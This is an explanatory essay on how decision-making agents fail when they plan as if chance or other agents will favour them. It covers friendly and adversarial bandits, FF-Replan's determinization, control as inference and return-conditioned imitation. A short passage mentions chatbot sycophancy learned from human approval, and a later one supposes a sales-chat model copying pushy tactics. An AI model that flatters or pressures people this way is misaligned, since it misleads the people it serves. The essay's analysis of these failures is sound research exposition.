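# How agents fail when they assume a helpful world

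## What it means to assume a helpful world

An agent makes a helpful-world assumption when it plans as if whatever it does not control will favour its goal. What it does not control may be chance, facts it has yet to learn, the behaviour of other agents, or the judgement of whoever grades its work. People often plan this way. For example, a host might invite eight friends to dinner, ask each of them to bring a dish, and cook nothing. This saves the host an afternoon of cooking if the friends bring food, but there is no dinner if they all bring wine instead.

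Computer programs that make decisions can plan like this host. Designers sometimes build in the assumption on purpose. It can also follow from the mathematics they chose, or the program can learn it in training, and in those cases it may take a while before anyone notices. Much of the research on the problem uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from rewards.

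### Agents, policies and returns

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the agent in reinforcement learning as whatever learns and makes decisions, and the environment as everything outside it. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, a number the agent tries to maximize over time.

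A Markov decision process models a task by listing the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. The agent chooses the actions but not the probabilities, and most problems with assuming a helpful world start when an agent plans as though it chose both.

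A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. The return is the total reward the agent collects over an episode, often with later rewards counted for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. When γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and when γ = 0.9, an endless stream of rewards of 1 adds up to 10.

The simplest tasks have a single state, so nothing the agent does now changes what it can do later. Researchers call such a task a bandit, after the slot machine. The agent pulls one of several arms, receives a reward, and then chooses again.

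### Best case, average and worst case

An action's payoff depends partly on things outside the agent's control, so to compare two actions, the agent has to reduce each one's possible payoffs to a single number, which economists call a certainty equivalent. It could be the best possible payoff, the average weighted by probability, or the worst. In the dinner example, suppose the host thinks the guests are equally likely to bring food or not.

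| The host cooks | Guests bring food | Guests bring nothing | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | −10 | **10** | 0 | −10 |
| One main dish | 8 | 2 | 8 | **5** | 2 |
| The whole meal | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** |

A host who plans for the best case cooks nothing, one who plans for the average case makes the main dish, and one who plans for the worst case spends the day cooking the whole meal. All three would quote the same odds, but the best-case host ignores them and would cook nothing even if the friends had let everyone down nine times out of ten.

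Reinforcement learning normally values an action by its average payoff, which requires probabilities the agent may not have. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) distinguish risk, where the agent can work out the probabilities (as with a roulette wheel), from ambiguity, where it cannot. One cautious response to ambiguity is to keep several candidate models of the world, compute the action's average payoff under each, and value the action by the lowest of these averages. As evidence comes in, the models converge and the rule reduces to the ordinary average.

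The plain worst-case rule needs no probabilities. It long dominated in chess and similar games, where programs chose the move that does best against a perfect opponent. But according to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), researchers recognised that real players have biases and limited computing power, and that a program that accounts for those limits can do better than worst-case play.

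### One scale from adversarial to friendly

Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, built a model in which a single number moves the environment from hostile through neutral to helpful. The model covers one round. The agent picks an action X, the environment picks a response Z, and U(X, Z) is the payoff to the agent. Each side has a baseline strategy Q, the probabilities it would use if it had no information about the other. Each side can move from there to a new strategy P, but at a cost that grows with the distance. One formula holds all of this:

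J = E[U(X, Z)] − (1/α) · KL(P(X) ‖ Q(X)) − (1/β) · KL(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z))

The first term is the expected payoff, from which the formula subtracts one penalty for the agent's deviation from its baseline and another for the environment's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero when the two are the same. The number α sets how freely the agent can depart from its baseline. It has to stay there when α = 0, and it can optimise almost without restraint when α is large.

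The size of β likewise sets how far the environment can move from its baseline, and its sign sets the direction. When β is positive, the environment's strategy maximizes J, and Ortega and Legg call the environment friendly. When β is negative, its strategy minimizes J, and the environment is adversarial. When β is zero, the environment stays at its baseline whatever the agent does, as in ordinary indifferent chance.

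For a given strategy of the agent, the environment's best response has a simple form:

P(z) is proportional to Q(z) · exp(β · U(z)),

where U(z) is the agent's expected payoff if the environment plays z. With a positive β, responses that suit the agent become likelier than the baseline by an exponential factor. With a negative β they become rarer. "Friendly" means this relation and nothing more, so the word can apply to a human partner, a slot machine or the weather. Note also what the environment reacts to. Its response depends on the agent's strategy, as if a spy had handed over the agent's plan, but not on the particular action that the agent's dice then select.

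Ortega and Legg illustrate this with four bandits, each with two arms. In every round the bandit places a reward of 1 behind one arm and nothing behind the other. All four share a baseline that puts the reward behind arm 1 with probability 0.4 and behind arm 2 with probability 0.6. They differ only in β. The agent plays 1,000 rounds against each, once by flipping a fair coin and once by pulling arm 1 500 times and then arm 2 500 times. The response formula implies these average rewards per pull:

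| Bandit | β | Coin flips | Arm 1, predictably | Arm 2, predictably | 500 pulls of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B, friendly | 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| C, adversarial | −1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| D, very adversarial | −2 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For instance, the entry for bandit B and arm 1 is 0.4e / (0.4e + 0.6) ≈ 0.64, where 0.4 is the baseline and e is about 2.72.

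Both strategies pull each arm about half the time, but only the coin-flipping agent does equally well against every bandit, because a bandit cannot help or hurt an agent that favours neither arm on any given pull. A predictable agent gains from a friendly bandit and loses to an adversarial one. Friendly environments therefore reward committing to a plan, while adversarial ones reward randomising.

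### Why a friendly environment makes risky actions look good

Suppose the agent commits to one action, and the environment then helps or hinders as much as β allows. The value of the action, after subtracting the environment's deviation cost, is (1/β) · log E[exp(β · payoff)], with the expectation taken under the baseline. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) gives the limits of this expression. It approaches the worst payoff as β falls towards minus infinity, equals the average at zero, and approaches the best payoff as β rises towards infinity. The three rules for the dinner are therefore points on one scale. With the numbers in the dinner table, the host cooks the whole meal when β is below about −0.24, the main dish from there up to about 0.15, and nothing above that, so the host can end up cooking nothing without assuming the best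 case.

The expression is easiest to read when payoffs follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A friendly environment can slide the whole curve upwards by some amount δ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence for that slide is δ²/(2σ²), so the environment picks the δ that maximises

μ + δ − δ²/(2βσ²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives δ = βσ². Put that back in, and the value of the action is

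μ + βσ² − βσ²/2 = μ + βσ²/2,

the mean plus β times half the variance. Half of what the agent gains from the slide goes on the deviation cost. Variance counts in an action's favour because a wide curve is cheap to move: a payoff one unit higher was already fairly likely under it, whereas under a narrow curve the same shift demands outcomes that hardly ever happen.

Ortega and Legg tested the effect on a bandit with four arms. The arms' means rose in even steps from −0.2 to 0.2 while their standard deviations fell from 2 to 1, so the arm with the highest mean was also the least variable. They gave the agent an α of 30, close to full freedom, and varied β from −3 to 3. Near β = 0, the agent mostly pulled the arm with the highest mean. In adversarial environments (β < 0), it spread its pulls over several arms, because the bandit would lower the payoff of any arm the agent clearly favoured. In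 friendly environments (β > 0), it settled on a single arm, but as β grew, that arm had a lower mean and a higher variance.

Their Gaussians were truncated and cut into discrete steps, so the formula for ordinary Gaussians will not reproduce their switching points exactly, but it does show how little friendliness the switch requires. The steadiest arm is worth 0.2 + 0.5β and the wildest is worth −0.2 + 2β, which are equal when β is about 0.27. Above that, the agent prefers the wildest arm, even though its average reward is negative. It switches straight from the steadiest arm to the wildest because neither of the two middle arms is ever the best. The choice is right if β really is 0.3, but if the environment is indifferent, the agent gives up 0.4 per pull on average and accepts twice the spread.

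Delétang and colleagues found the same pattern in a task with many steps. Their agents had 25 steps to cross a small grid to a reward worth one point, and they lost a point for each step spent in water. Half the time, a strong wind pushed the agent one square in a random direction. The researchers trained five agents, with β from −0.8 to 0.8, using a learning rule that matches the formula exactly for Gaussian payoffs and approximately otherwise. Over 1,000 runs, the share of time in the water rose steadily with β. The agents with a high β took the shortest route, along the water's edge, which works well if the wind is favorable. The most cautious agent took the longest route and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The agent with β = 0 had the highest average return.

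### What "optimism" refers to

Researchers use the word "optimism" for quite different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Assuming a helpful world can be a belief about what the world is like. A host who thinks the guests are 95 per cent likely to bring food is optimistic in this sense, and may be right. If the estimate is too high, evidence should bring it down after a few evenings when the guests bring nothing.

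An agent can also assume a helpful world deliberately, as a way to learn, without believing that the world is helpful. Under the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, the agent chooses the action that would be best if everything still unknown were as good as the evidence allows, because it learns the truth by trying the action. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, begin their treatment of bandits with random payoffs with this principle.

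Finally, optimism can be an unintended side effect of how a designer sets up planning. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes a case in which the designer treats planning as inferring which actions the agent probably took, given that everything went well. This works when outcomes don't depend on chance. When they do, assuming that everything went well changes the odds of chance outcomes as well as the odds of actions, and the agent values the next state by log E[exp(value)] instead of the average. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 one time in a hundred, and otherwise to a state worth −1,000. Its average value is about −990, but the logarithmic formula gives 5.39, so the agent would prefer it to a certain 5. Levine describes such an agent as assuming it has some control over how its environment works. His solution is to hold the environment's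 probabilities fixed while adjusting the policy, so that the agent again values the next state by its average.

Training can have the same effect, as Grau-Moya and colleagues showed by manipulating the outcomes their agents saw. The agents chose between two urns of ten marbles, where a green marble paid 1, a white one nothing and a red one −1. During training, the researchers drew several possible outcomes for each choice and favoured those the agent valued highly (helpful training, with a positive β) or those it valued least (hostile training, with a negative β). At test time, the agents chose between a safe urn with only white marbles and a risky urn whose mixture varied across all possibilities. Agents from helpful training tended to choose the risky urn, especially when its payoffs varied widely, while agents from hostile training mostly chose the safe one. In pilot runs, even keeping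 the better of two draws made the agents' attitude to risk so extreme that the researchers switched to a gentler method.

These agents had correctly learned what was rewarded in the world they trained in. They had no identifiable false belief, and no formula in their code favoured luck. Sycophancy in chatbots, the habit of flattering or agreeing with a person when accuracy calls for something else, also comes from training, in which human approval was the reward.

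### When a false assumption does harm

A false assumption doesn't always lead to a worse decision. Suppose the host's friends bring food nine times out of ten. Assuming they always will is then false, but cooking nothing averages 8 against 7.4 for the main dish, so the best-case host still makes the choice with the best average. Similarly, an agent built for the friendly bandit B always pulls arm 2 and expects 0.80 per pull. Against the indifferent bandit A it gets 0.60, so its forecast is wrong, but no strategy does better there. Against the adversarial bandit C, always pulling arm 2 gets 0.36, while choosing arms by coin flip would get 0.50.

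What happens after the assumption fails is therefore the main concern. Three questions address it, and they apply to planners and game partners as much as to chatbots.

Tasks differ in whether the agent can recover from a mistake. A bad pull of a bandit's arm loses the agent one payoff but doesn't affect the next pull. An agent that wades into the water in Delétang and colleagues' task can walk out again. Other tasks contain traps, which are states with lasting bad consequences from which the agent cannot recover, and a single stroke of bad luck may be enough to put the agent in one.

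The agent that expects 0.80 and receives 0.60 would find the gap hard to miss after a hundred pulls or so, if it keeps a record of what it receives and compares that record with its forecast. It also has to be able to change. But Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement-learning algorithms can settle on an inferior policy with no diagnostic sign that anything is wrong.

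A policy is exploitable when another party can gain at the agent's expense by behaving in ways the agent did not allow for. An opponent who has worked out the agent's plan will target its weak point, which bad luck has no tendency to do. Bandit A's rewards do not depend on the agent's plan, whereas Bandits C and D put the reward where a predictable agent is less likely to look.

An agent that treats every environment with suspicion also loses reward. If it chooses by coin flip against the friendly bandit B, it earns 0.50 when it could have earned 0.80. Ortega and Legg warn in closing that agents that cannot tell such environments apart will play worse than they could, "even in the friendly case". An agent that has enough time does better to estimate β from experience. In *Reactive bandits with attitude*, Ortega, Kim and Lee (2015) did this for an earlier version of the model, with an agent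 that updates its estimate of the bandit's attitude after every reward. In the results on their poster, the agent learned the true value very quickly and its play converged on the best strategy, while UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm built on optimism in the face of uncertainty, never converged on it.

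## Planners that treat lucky outcomes as if they could choose them

An agent can estimate how friendly its environment is only if it keeps track of the probabilities of different outcomes. FF-Replan, which won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004, discarded those probabilities before planning. Most of its rivals treated each problem as a Markov decision process and reasoned about the probabilities. In *FF-Replan*, Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) describe their planner as something of a strawman and hope that other researchers will soon outperform it.

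A planning program has to find a way to reach a goal from a starting state, using a given list of actions. In classical planning, every action has one result, and programs such as FF, the planner that FF-Replan uses, solve large problems quickly. In probabilistic planning, an action may have several results, each with a known probability. A full solution has to cover every state that chance might produce, and there can be too many to work through.

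FF-Replan avoids this work by turning the probabilistic problem into a classical one. It gives the classical problem to FF and carries out the plan FF returns. If an action leads to an unexpected state, FF-Replan calls FF again from there, repeating this until it reaches the goal or runs out of time.

### Two ways to take chance out of a problem

Planning researchers call this conversion determinization, and Yoon and colleagues tried two kinds. Single-outcome determinization keeps only one result of each action. The version that won in 2004 kept the most probable one. All-outcomes determinization keeps every result and turns each one into a separate action. Rolling a die, for example, becomes six actions, one of which is "roll a six". A planner that needs a six puts "roll a six" in its plan. To execute that step, FF-Replan translates it back into the only action it has, rolling the die.

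In the all-outcomes version, the planner picks the result of each action as well as the action, so it can pick whichever result helps most. This is best-case planning, the far friendly end of the β scale. Yoon and colleagues expected it to do well where the helpful result is also the likely one, which they thought was often true of real problems. FF-Replan takes an action only if some sequence of results, however improbable, leads from that action to the goal. But nothing steers it away from traps, which planning researchers call dead ends, and once it is in one it stops acting because no plan leads out.

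*Climber* (Thiébaux and Little, 2008) gives a very small problem that exposes this weakness. A person is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen, and the goal is to reach the ground alive. If the person calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back up, and climbing down it is safe. Climbing down without the ladder takes one action instead of two, but carries a 40 per cent chance of a fatal fall. (The file's comments give even odds, but the code uses 0.4.)

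The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* works through three ways of removing chance from this problem:

| Conversion | Cost of climbing alone | Cost of calling for help and using the ladder | The person | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-outcome, shortest plan | 1 | 2 | climbs | 60% |
| All-outcomes, shortest plan | 1 | 2 | climbs | 60% |
| All-outcomes, likeliest plan | 0.51 | 0 | calls for help | 100% |

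Single-outcome determinization keeps only the most probable result of climbing, which is survival, so the planner ignores the chance of death and treats climbing as a safe one-step plan. All-outcomes determinization turns "climb and survive" and "climb and die" into separate actions that take one step each, and the planner picks "climb and survive". In both cases the person climbs, and replanning can't help if they die.

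If the climb were more dangerous, with 90 per cent of attempts fatal, the two versions would choose differently. The single-outcome planner would keep only the fatal result, so it would call for help instead of climbing. The all-outcomes planner would still climb, because the odds don't change the length of the shortest plan.

The conversion in the last row of the table accounts for probability by giving each result a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. The plan with the lowest total penalty is then the one most likely to run exactly as written. Climbing alone has a penalty of −log 0.6, or 0.51, and the ladder route has a penalty of zero because every step is certain. This rule gets the climber down safely, but it can go wrong elsewhere because it looks at one sequence of events at a time. Suppose the roof also had an awning and an old fire escape. Jumping onto the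 awning works half the time and is otherwise fatal. The fire escape drops the person at one of three landings, each with probability 0.3, and all three lead safely to the ground, but one time in ten it collapses. The fire escape is therefore safe with probability 0.9, but each safe sequence has a probability of only 0.3, compared with 0.5 for a successful jump, so if these were the only two ways down, the planner would jump.

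### How FF-Replan won

The competition organisers tested planners over the internet. A server sent each planner a starting state and a goal, then simulated the world, drawing a random result for every action the planner chose. Each planner had up to 30 trials on each problem, and in 2004 it had 15 minutes for all 30. The organisers counted how many trials reached the goal and how many actions the successful trials took.

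The winning entry used single-outcome determinization. Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on the same problems. The table gives the number of successes in 30 trials on some of them:

| 2004 problem | What can go wrong | Single-outcome | All-outcomes | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxworld (each of five problems) | A delivery goes to the wrong city | 30 | 30 | 30 |
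| Flat tyres, with roadside rescue | A rescue costs a penalty | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Flat tyres, no rescue | A flat with no spare ends the trip | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Air travel | A step usually fails and needs repeating | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Exploding blocks | A block destroys the table or another block | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Moving two disks at once can end in a dead end | 0 | 11 | 17 |

FF-Replan did best where it needed only a few extra steps to recover from a failure. In Boxworld it could drive on from the wrong city, and in Blocksworld, where the task is to build a tower, it could pick up a block it had dropped. The all-outcomes version succeeded in every trial of all 14 problems in these two domains. The single-outcome version succeeded in every trial of 12 problems and failed every trial of the other two, apparently because FF took too long to find plans.

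Yoon and colleagues suspect that FF was faster in the all-outcomes version because it could include failed pick-ups in its plans. Putting a block on the table normally takes two actions, picking it up and setting it down, but a failed pick-up also leaves the block on the table. The planner can therefore replace two actions with one, which speeds up the search, but the resulting plan relies on an accident the agent can't cause.

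The two flat-tyre problems are close to a controlled experiment. In both, the driver must choose a route, and only one has spare tyres along the way. In the problem where the driver can also call for roadside rescue, FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 trials. Without rescue, it succeeded in 7, while another planner still succeeded in 30.

Optimistic planning works well on the air-travel problem. Each journey ends with a step that is very unlikely to work, and the planner has to repeat it until it does. The single-outcome version keeps only the failure, so it finds no way to travel. The all-outcomes version assumes the step will work, tries again whenever it fails, and reaches the destination every time. When a planner can always try again, this false assumption delays it but doesn't stop it from reaching the goal.

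The 2006 competition seems at first to contradict this. *Results of Probabilistic Track in the 5th International Planning Competition* (Bonet and Givan, 2006) reports that the official winner, the planner FPG, succeeded in 54 per cent of 4,050 trials, which covered nine domains with 15 problems each. FF-Replan was not an official entrant, but Yoon and colleagues report results for the all-outcomes version that average about 77 per cent. Five of the nine domains contained dead ends, and FF-Replan beat every official entrant in three of those and came second in the other two.

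Yoon and colleagues credit much of FF-Replan's success to speed, since many of its rivals could not handle problems of this size. In a domain called Pitchcatch, for example, three of the four official entrants never reached the goal. Dead ends had also become easier to avoid. In the 2004 exploding-blocks problem, destroying the table made success impossible, and FF-Replan succeeded in 5 of 30 trials. In the 2006 version, destroying the table did not immediately rule out success, and FF-Replan succeeded in 52 per cent of trials.

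FF-Replan succeeded 82 per cent of the time in the 2006 flat-tyre domain. Yoon and colleagues say that many of the problems needed no careful choice of route, and that the planner seems to have been lucky on the rest. Luck is the less convincing part of this explanation, because the planner had 30 trials at every problem. Yoon and colleagues suggest that future organisers use a replanner while designing their problems, to make sure that it does badly on some.

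### When the probabilities matter

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out which problems make a planner do worse if it ignores probabilities, and called them probabilistically interesting. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* summarises their conditions. There must be more than one route to the goal, and the agent's choice of action must affect which route it ends up on. There must also be a dead end, and a point where the agent's choice makes reaching it more or less likely while every option still has some chance of reaching the goal.

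The climber problem meets all of these conditions. Blocksworld fails the last one because it has no dead ends. A problem in which every option carries the same risk of disaster also fails it, because knowing the odds would not change the choice. A dead end also does no harm if no action on a route to the goal can lead to it. Even an all-outcomes planner avoids actions that lead only to such dead ends, because none of their outcomes helps reach the goal.

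These conditions concern whether the agent reaches the goal, but how long it takes can matter too. If a door opens on one push in a hundred and the way round it takes five steps that always work, an all-outcomes planner counts the door as a single step and keeps pushing, which takes 100 pushes on average. In Pitchcatch, FF-Replan averaged 588 actions in its successful trials and FPG averaged 20, although FPG succeeded less than half as often and may have solved only the easier problems. In *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, Pineda and Zilberstein (2019) judge planners by the expected cost of reaching the goal and warn that a determinized plan can be arbitrarily worse than the best one on this measure.

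### Repairs that bring the odds back

One way to fix this is to draw the random outcomes before planning begins. In hindsight optimization, the program uses the true probabilities to draw a possible future, which determines how each action would turn out at each step. It then finds a plan for that future and repeats the process for many others. The planner still has advance information about the outcomes, but it can no longer choose them. In 40 per cent of the futures drawn for the climber, climbing without the ladder ends in a fall, and the planner has no "climb and survive" action to choose instead.

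The program's choice depends on how it combines the answers. In their 2007 paper, Yoon and colleagues suggest choosing the action that comes first in the most plans. This would not save the climber if the planner prefers short plans, because climbing is safe and quicker in 60 per cent of futures and would therefore be the first action in most plans. It works better to score each action by how often it can lead to the goal. Climbing then scores 60 per cent and calling for help scores 100.

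*Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008) presents a planner, built on this idea, that outperformed FF-Replan and several probabilistic planners on many problems. The planner needs a lot of computing because it may have to solve dozens of planning problems before it takes a single step. *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for On-line Probabilistic Planning* (Yoon, Ruml and colleagues, 2010) describes the method as effective but "computationally very expensive".

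Planning with hindsight is still somewhat too optimistic. Suppose the climber could cross to a balcony where two ropes hang, one of which will snap, and each is equally likely to be the bad one. In every sampled future, the planner knows which rope will hold and plans to use it, so crossing to the balcony scores 100 per cent, the same as calling for help. A real climber would have to guess, and would die half the time. The planner doesn't choose which rope snaps, but it wrongly assumes it will know which one before it has to act.

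Yoon and colleagues also tried a simpler repair called policy rollout. The program simulates each available action under the true probabilities, uses FF-Replan to choose the remaining actions in each trial, and compares the average results. A prototype clearly outperformed plain FF-Replan in the 2006 exploding-blocks domain.

Pineda and Zilberstein instead let the planner account for a limited amount of bad luck. They label some results of each action as primary and the rest as exceptions, and the planner allows for at most k exceptions in any run. With one primary result per action and k = 0, this is the single-outcome method that won in 2004. With k = 1, the planner uses the true probabilities until one exception has happened, so it accounts for the 40 per cent chance of a fall and calls for help. But a problem that allows exceptions still involves chance, so a fast classical planner like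 FF cannot solve it, and the number of states to consider grows with k.

### The same error from conditioning on success

FF-Replan's designers knowingly deleted the probabilities. But an agent can count on luck even when its designer keeps every probability and applies the rules of probability correctly. This happens in control as inference, a method Levine describes that plans by assuming success.

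To make this precise, Levine attaches a yes-or-no variable to each step, which records whether the step was a success, and sets its probability to

P(success | s, a) = exp(r(s, a)),

where s is the state, a the action and r the reward. A reward of 0 makes success certain, and lower rewards make it exponentially less likely. Positive rewards would give probabilities above 1, but one can treat exp(r) as a weight instead of a probability and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

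Now let M(s, a) be the probability that this step and all later steps are successes if the agent takes action a in state s. The current step has to succeed, and so does everything after it, so

M(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) · E[M(s′)].

Here s′ is the next state, the expectation uses the environment's true probabilities, and M(s′) is the chance of success from s′ onwards, before the agent has picked its next action. Writing Q(s, a) for log M(s, a) and V(s) for log M(s), and taking logarithms of both sides, gives

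Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)].

If the action has only one possible result, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving r + V(s′), the usual way to value an action in reinforcement learning. They do not cancel when chance is involved, and the exponential then gives the best results a very large weight.

Take a gamble that leads to a state worth +10 with probability 0.01 and to a state worth −10 otherwise, with no reward along the way. Its average is 0.1 − 9.9 = −9.8. The formula gives

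log(0.01 · e¹⁰ + 0.99 · e⁻¹⁰) = log(220.26 + 0.00004) ≈ 5.4.

The loss contributes almost nothing to this total, which is why the earlier example, with a loss of 1,000, gave the same answer. An agent using this method picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q). If it can either take the gamble or walk away with 0, it gambles 99.5 per cent of the time. It would favour the gamble whenever the chance of winning exceeded about 1 in 22,000, whereas an agent that used averages would need a chance above one half.

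Given that things went well, Bayes' rule implies that an agent that took the gamble lost it only about once in five million times. This inference about the past is correct, but the agent uses it to plan for a future in which nothing guarantees that things will go well.

The agent's recklessness depends on the scale of the rewards. If the same gamble pays +1 or −1, the formula gives it a value of −0.94, close to its average of −0.98, and the agent favours walking away. A designer who multiplies all the rewards by ten, perhaps to make training easier, could therefore cause the same agent to take the gamble.

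Levine's remedy uses variational inference, a technique that replaces a difficult probability distribution with the closest match from a simpler family. The difficult distribution here covers whole episodes, including both what the agent did and how the environment responded. If the match is free to alter both, it will copy the world in which gambles pay off. Holding the environment's probabilities fixed prevents this, and the best match is then the policy that maximises

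E[sum of r(s, a) − log π(a | s)],

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The first part is the expected total reward, and the second rewards the policy for staying somewhat random. Working backwards from the last step as before now gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)].

The gamble is worth −9.8 again, and an agent that could decline it and get 0 would take it only about once in 18,000 times, because of the randomness that the second part encourages. V(s) is still the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over the agent's own actions, which favours the best of them. This is harmless because the agent chooses its own actions.

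The new answer, −9.8, is a poor approximation to the original inference problem's exact value of 5.4. It is still the better basis for a decision, because the exact calculation solves a problem that the agent has no reason to solve. Levine first calls the departure from exact inference a little unsatisfying, then shows that it is a standard form of variational inference with a restriction on what may vary.

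### Imitating episodes that ended well

An agent can make this error without planning, by copying what it did in past episodes that ended well. Such agents learn by offline reinforcement learning, in which, as Rawat explains, the analyst has a fixed log of past decisions and cannot change how anyone made them. Decision Transformer, a method from 2021, uses the log to train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. The network learns to predict each action from the states of an episode and the return that followed. To use it, someone specifies the return they want, and the agent takes an action that the network predicts.

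This works if the actions that preceded a high return are the actions that cause one. By Bayes' rule, the network learns that

P(a | s, R) is proportional to P(a | s) · P(R | s, a),

where R is the return. An action gets credit for how often it appears in the log and how often R followed it. What happened on all the other occasions does not enter the formula.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates the problem with a task in which the agent chooses once among three actions. One action always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles whose average reward is negative. Each action appears equally often in the log. Among the episodes with a reward of 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used a gamble whose average reward is −2.5. These shares imply that this gamble gives 1 half the time and −6 on average the rest of the time.

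If someone asks the trained agent for a return of 1, it copies those shares. Its average return is

(2/3) · 1 + (1/3) · (−2.5) ≈ −0.17,

even though an action that guarantees exactly the requested return was available all along. The agent has no record of the losses to learn from here, because the episodes in which the gamble lost did not return 1.

More data does not help, because the agent has already learned the correct shares. A larger log would only make its estimates of the one third and the two thirds more precise. The result does depend on how the people or programs that produced the log behaved. If they had taken this gamble nine times in ten and the safe action otherwise, about 82 per cent of the episodes that paid 1 would be lucky gambles, and the agent's average return would fall to about −1.9. Paster and colleagues trained the return-conditioned agent on anything from 5 per cent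 to all of a log of 5 million frames, and it did not improve with more data.

They also prove that an agent trained to imitate episodes that met a goal will reliably meet the goal itself if and only if knowing that an episode met the goal reveals nothing about how the environment responded beyond what the earlier states and actions already reveal. The theorem assumes that the agent has learned the frequencies in the log exactly and takes the whole history into account. An earlier draft considered only the most recent state and action, but other researchers found a counterexample.

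In the gambling task, knowing that a gamble returned 1 reveals that it won, so the condition fails. In a task without chance, the environment can respond to an action in only one way, so the condition always holds. The problem stayed hidden for a while because researchers had mostly tested these methods on simulated robots and Atari games, where chance plays little or no part.

The theorem doesn't depend on the type of network, and Paster and colleagues name conversation as one of the everyday tasks that involve chance. Suppose a company trains a language model on its sales chats, each labelled with whether the customer bought, and then asks the model for a chat that ends in a sale. The model would tend to copy whatever the salespeople said in successful chats, including a pushy opening that succeeded only with customers who had already decided to buy.

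Paster and colleagues' own method, ESPER, sorts the episodes into groups, relabels each episode with its group's average return, and trains the agent on those averages. The groups come from two networks that train against each other. One is trained to predict the environment's next state with the help of the group assignments. The other makes the assignments, and is trained to make them useful for predicting the agent's actions but useless for predicting the environment. In the gambling task, an ideal grouping puts all the episodes with the same action together. A gamble that happened to pay 1 is then labeled −2.5, like the gambles that lost, so an agent asked for a return of 1 has only the safe action to copy.

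They compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates the value of actions and deliberately keeps its estimates low, a form of pessimism. Besides the gambling task, they used two games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. An agent can win by playing well throughout, or it can stack four pieces on the right and hope. Half of the log came from a player that always stacked and hoped. The other game was a short version of the sliding puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random and the agent scores 1 if it builds a tile worth 128. These are the best average scores over three training runs, with 1 as the maximum:

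| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 (see below) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues give two incompatible figures for return conditioning in Connect Four. Their results table lists 0.80, but their text gives a maximum of 0.2, which corresponds to winning about 60 per cent of games. A simpler network trained in the same way scored 0.24. ESPER scores higher than either figure, but return conditioning beats CQL only if the 0.80 figure is right.

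CQL's perfect score on the gambling task shows that an agent does not need ESPER to avoid this error. Averaging over losses as well as wins is enough, and methods that estimate the value of each action already do this. ESPER's advantage is that users can still ask for a particular level of performance. In the game 2048, a user could set it to win anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent of games. On simulated robots, where chance hardly matters, it performed about as well as Decision Transformer.

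However, ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the environment behaves, because the labels can exclude the environment's luck only if the predicting network can detect it. Training two networks against each other is also sensitive to the settings, and different runs can group the same episodes differently. In the gambling task, Paster and colleagues trained several agents with different settings and found that those whose labels still contained information about the environment's luck earned less.

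## Exploring as if the unknown were good

FF-Replan starts with a list of everything each action can do. Most learning agents have no such list and can only find out what an action does by taking it. Experimenting can reduce an agent's reward, because the new action may be worse than a familiar one, but an agent that never experiments may keep choosing a mediocre option indefinitely.

Optimism in the face of uncertainty is one way for an agent to choose its experiments. The agent tries whichever option could still turn out best. If that option is good, the agent has found what it wanted. If it isn't, the rewards are lower than expected, so the agent lowers its estimate and turns to something else. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) says that "optimism will fade quickly" when the guess is wrong.

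### Upper confidence bounds

For a bandit, a short formula gives the best value that the evidence still allows for each arm. *Bandit theory part I* (2016) gives this version, for rewards between 0 and 1:

upper confidence bound = average reward from the arm so far + √(2 log T / N)

Here N is the number of times the agent has pulled the arm and T is the total number of pulls it will make. The agent always pulls the arm with the highest bound. The square root is a bonus for unfamiliarity that shrinks as the agent pulls the arm more. With probability at least 1 − 1/T, no arm's true mean ever exceeds its bound. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) analysed UCB1, which uses the total number of pulls so far in place of T.

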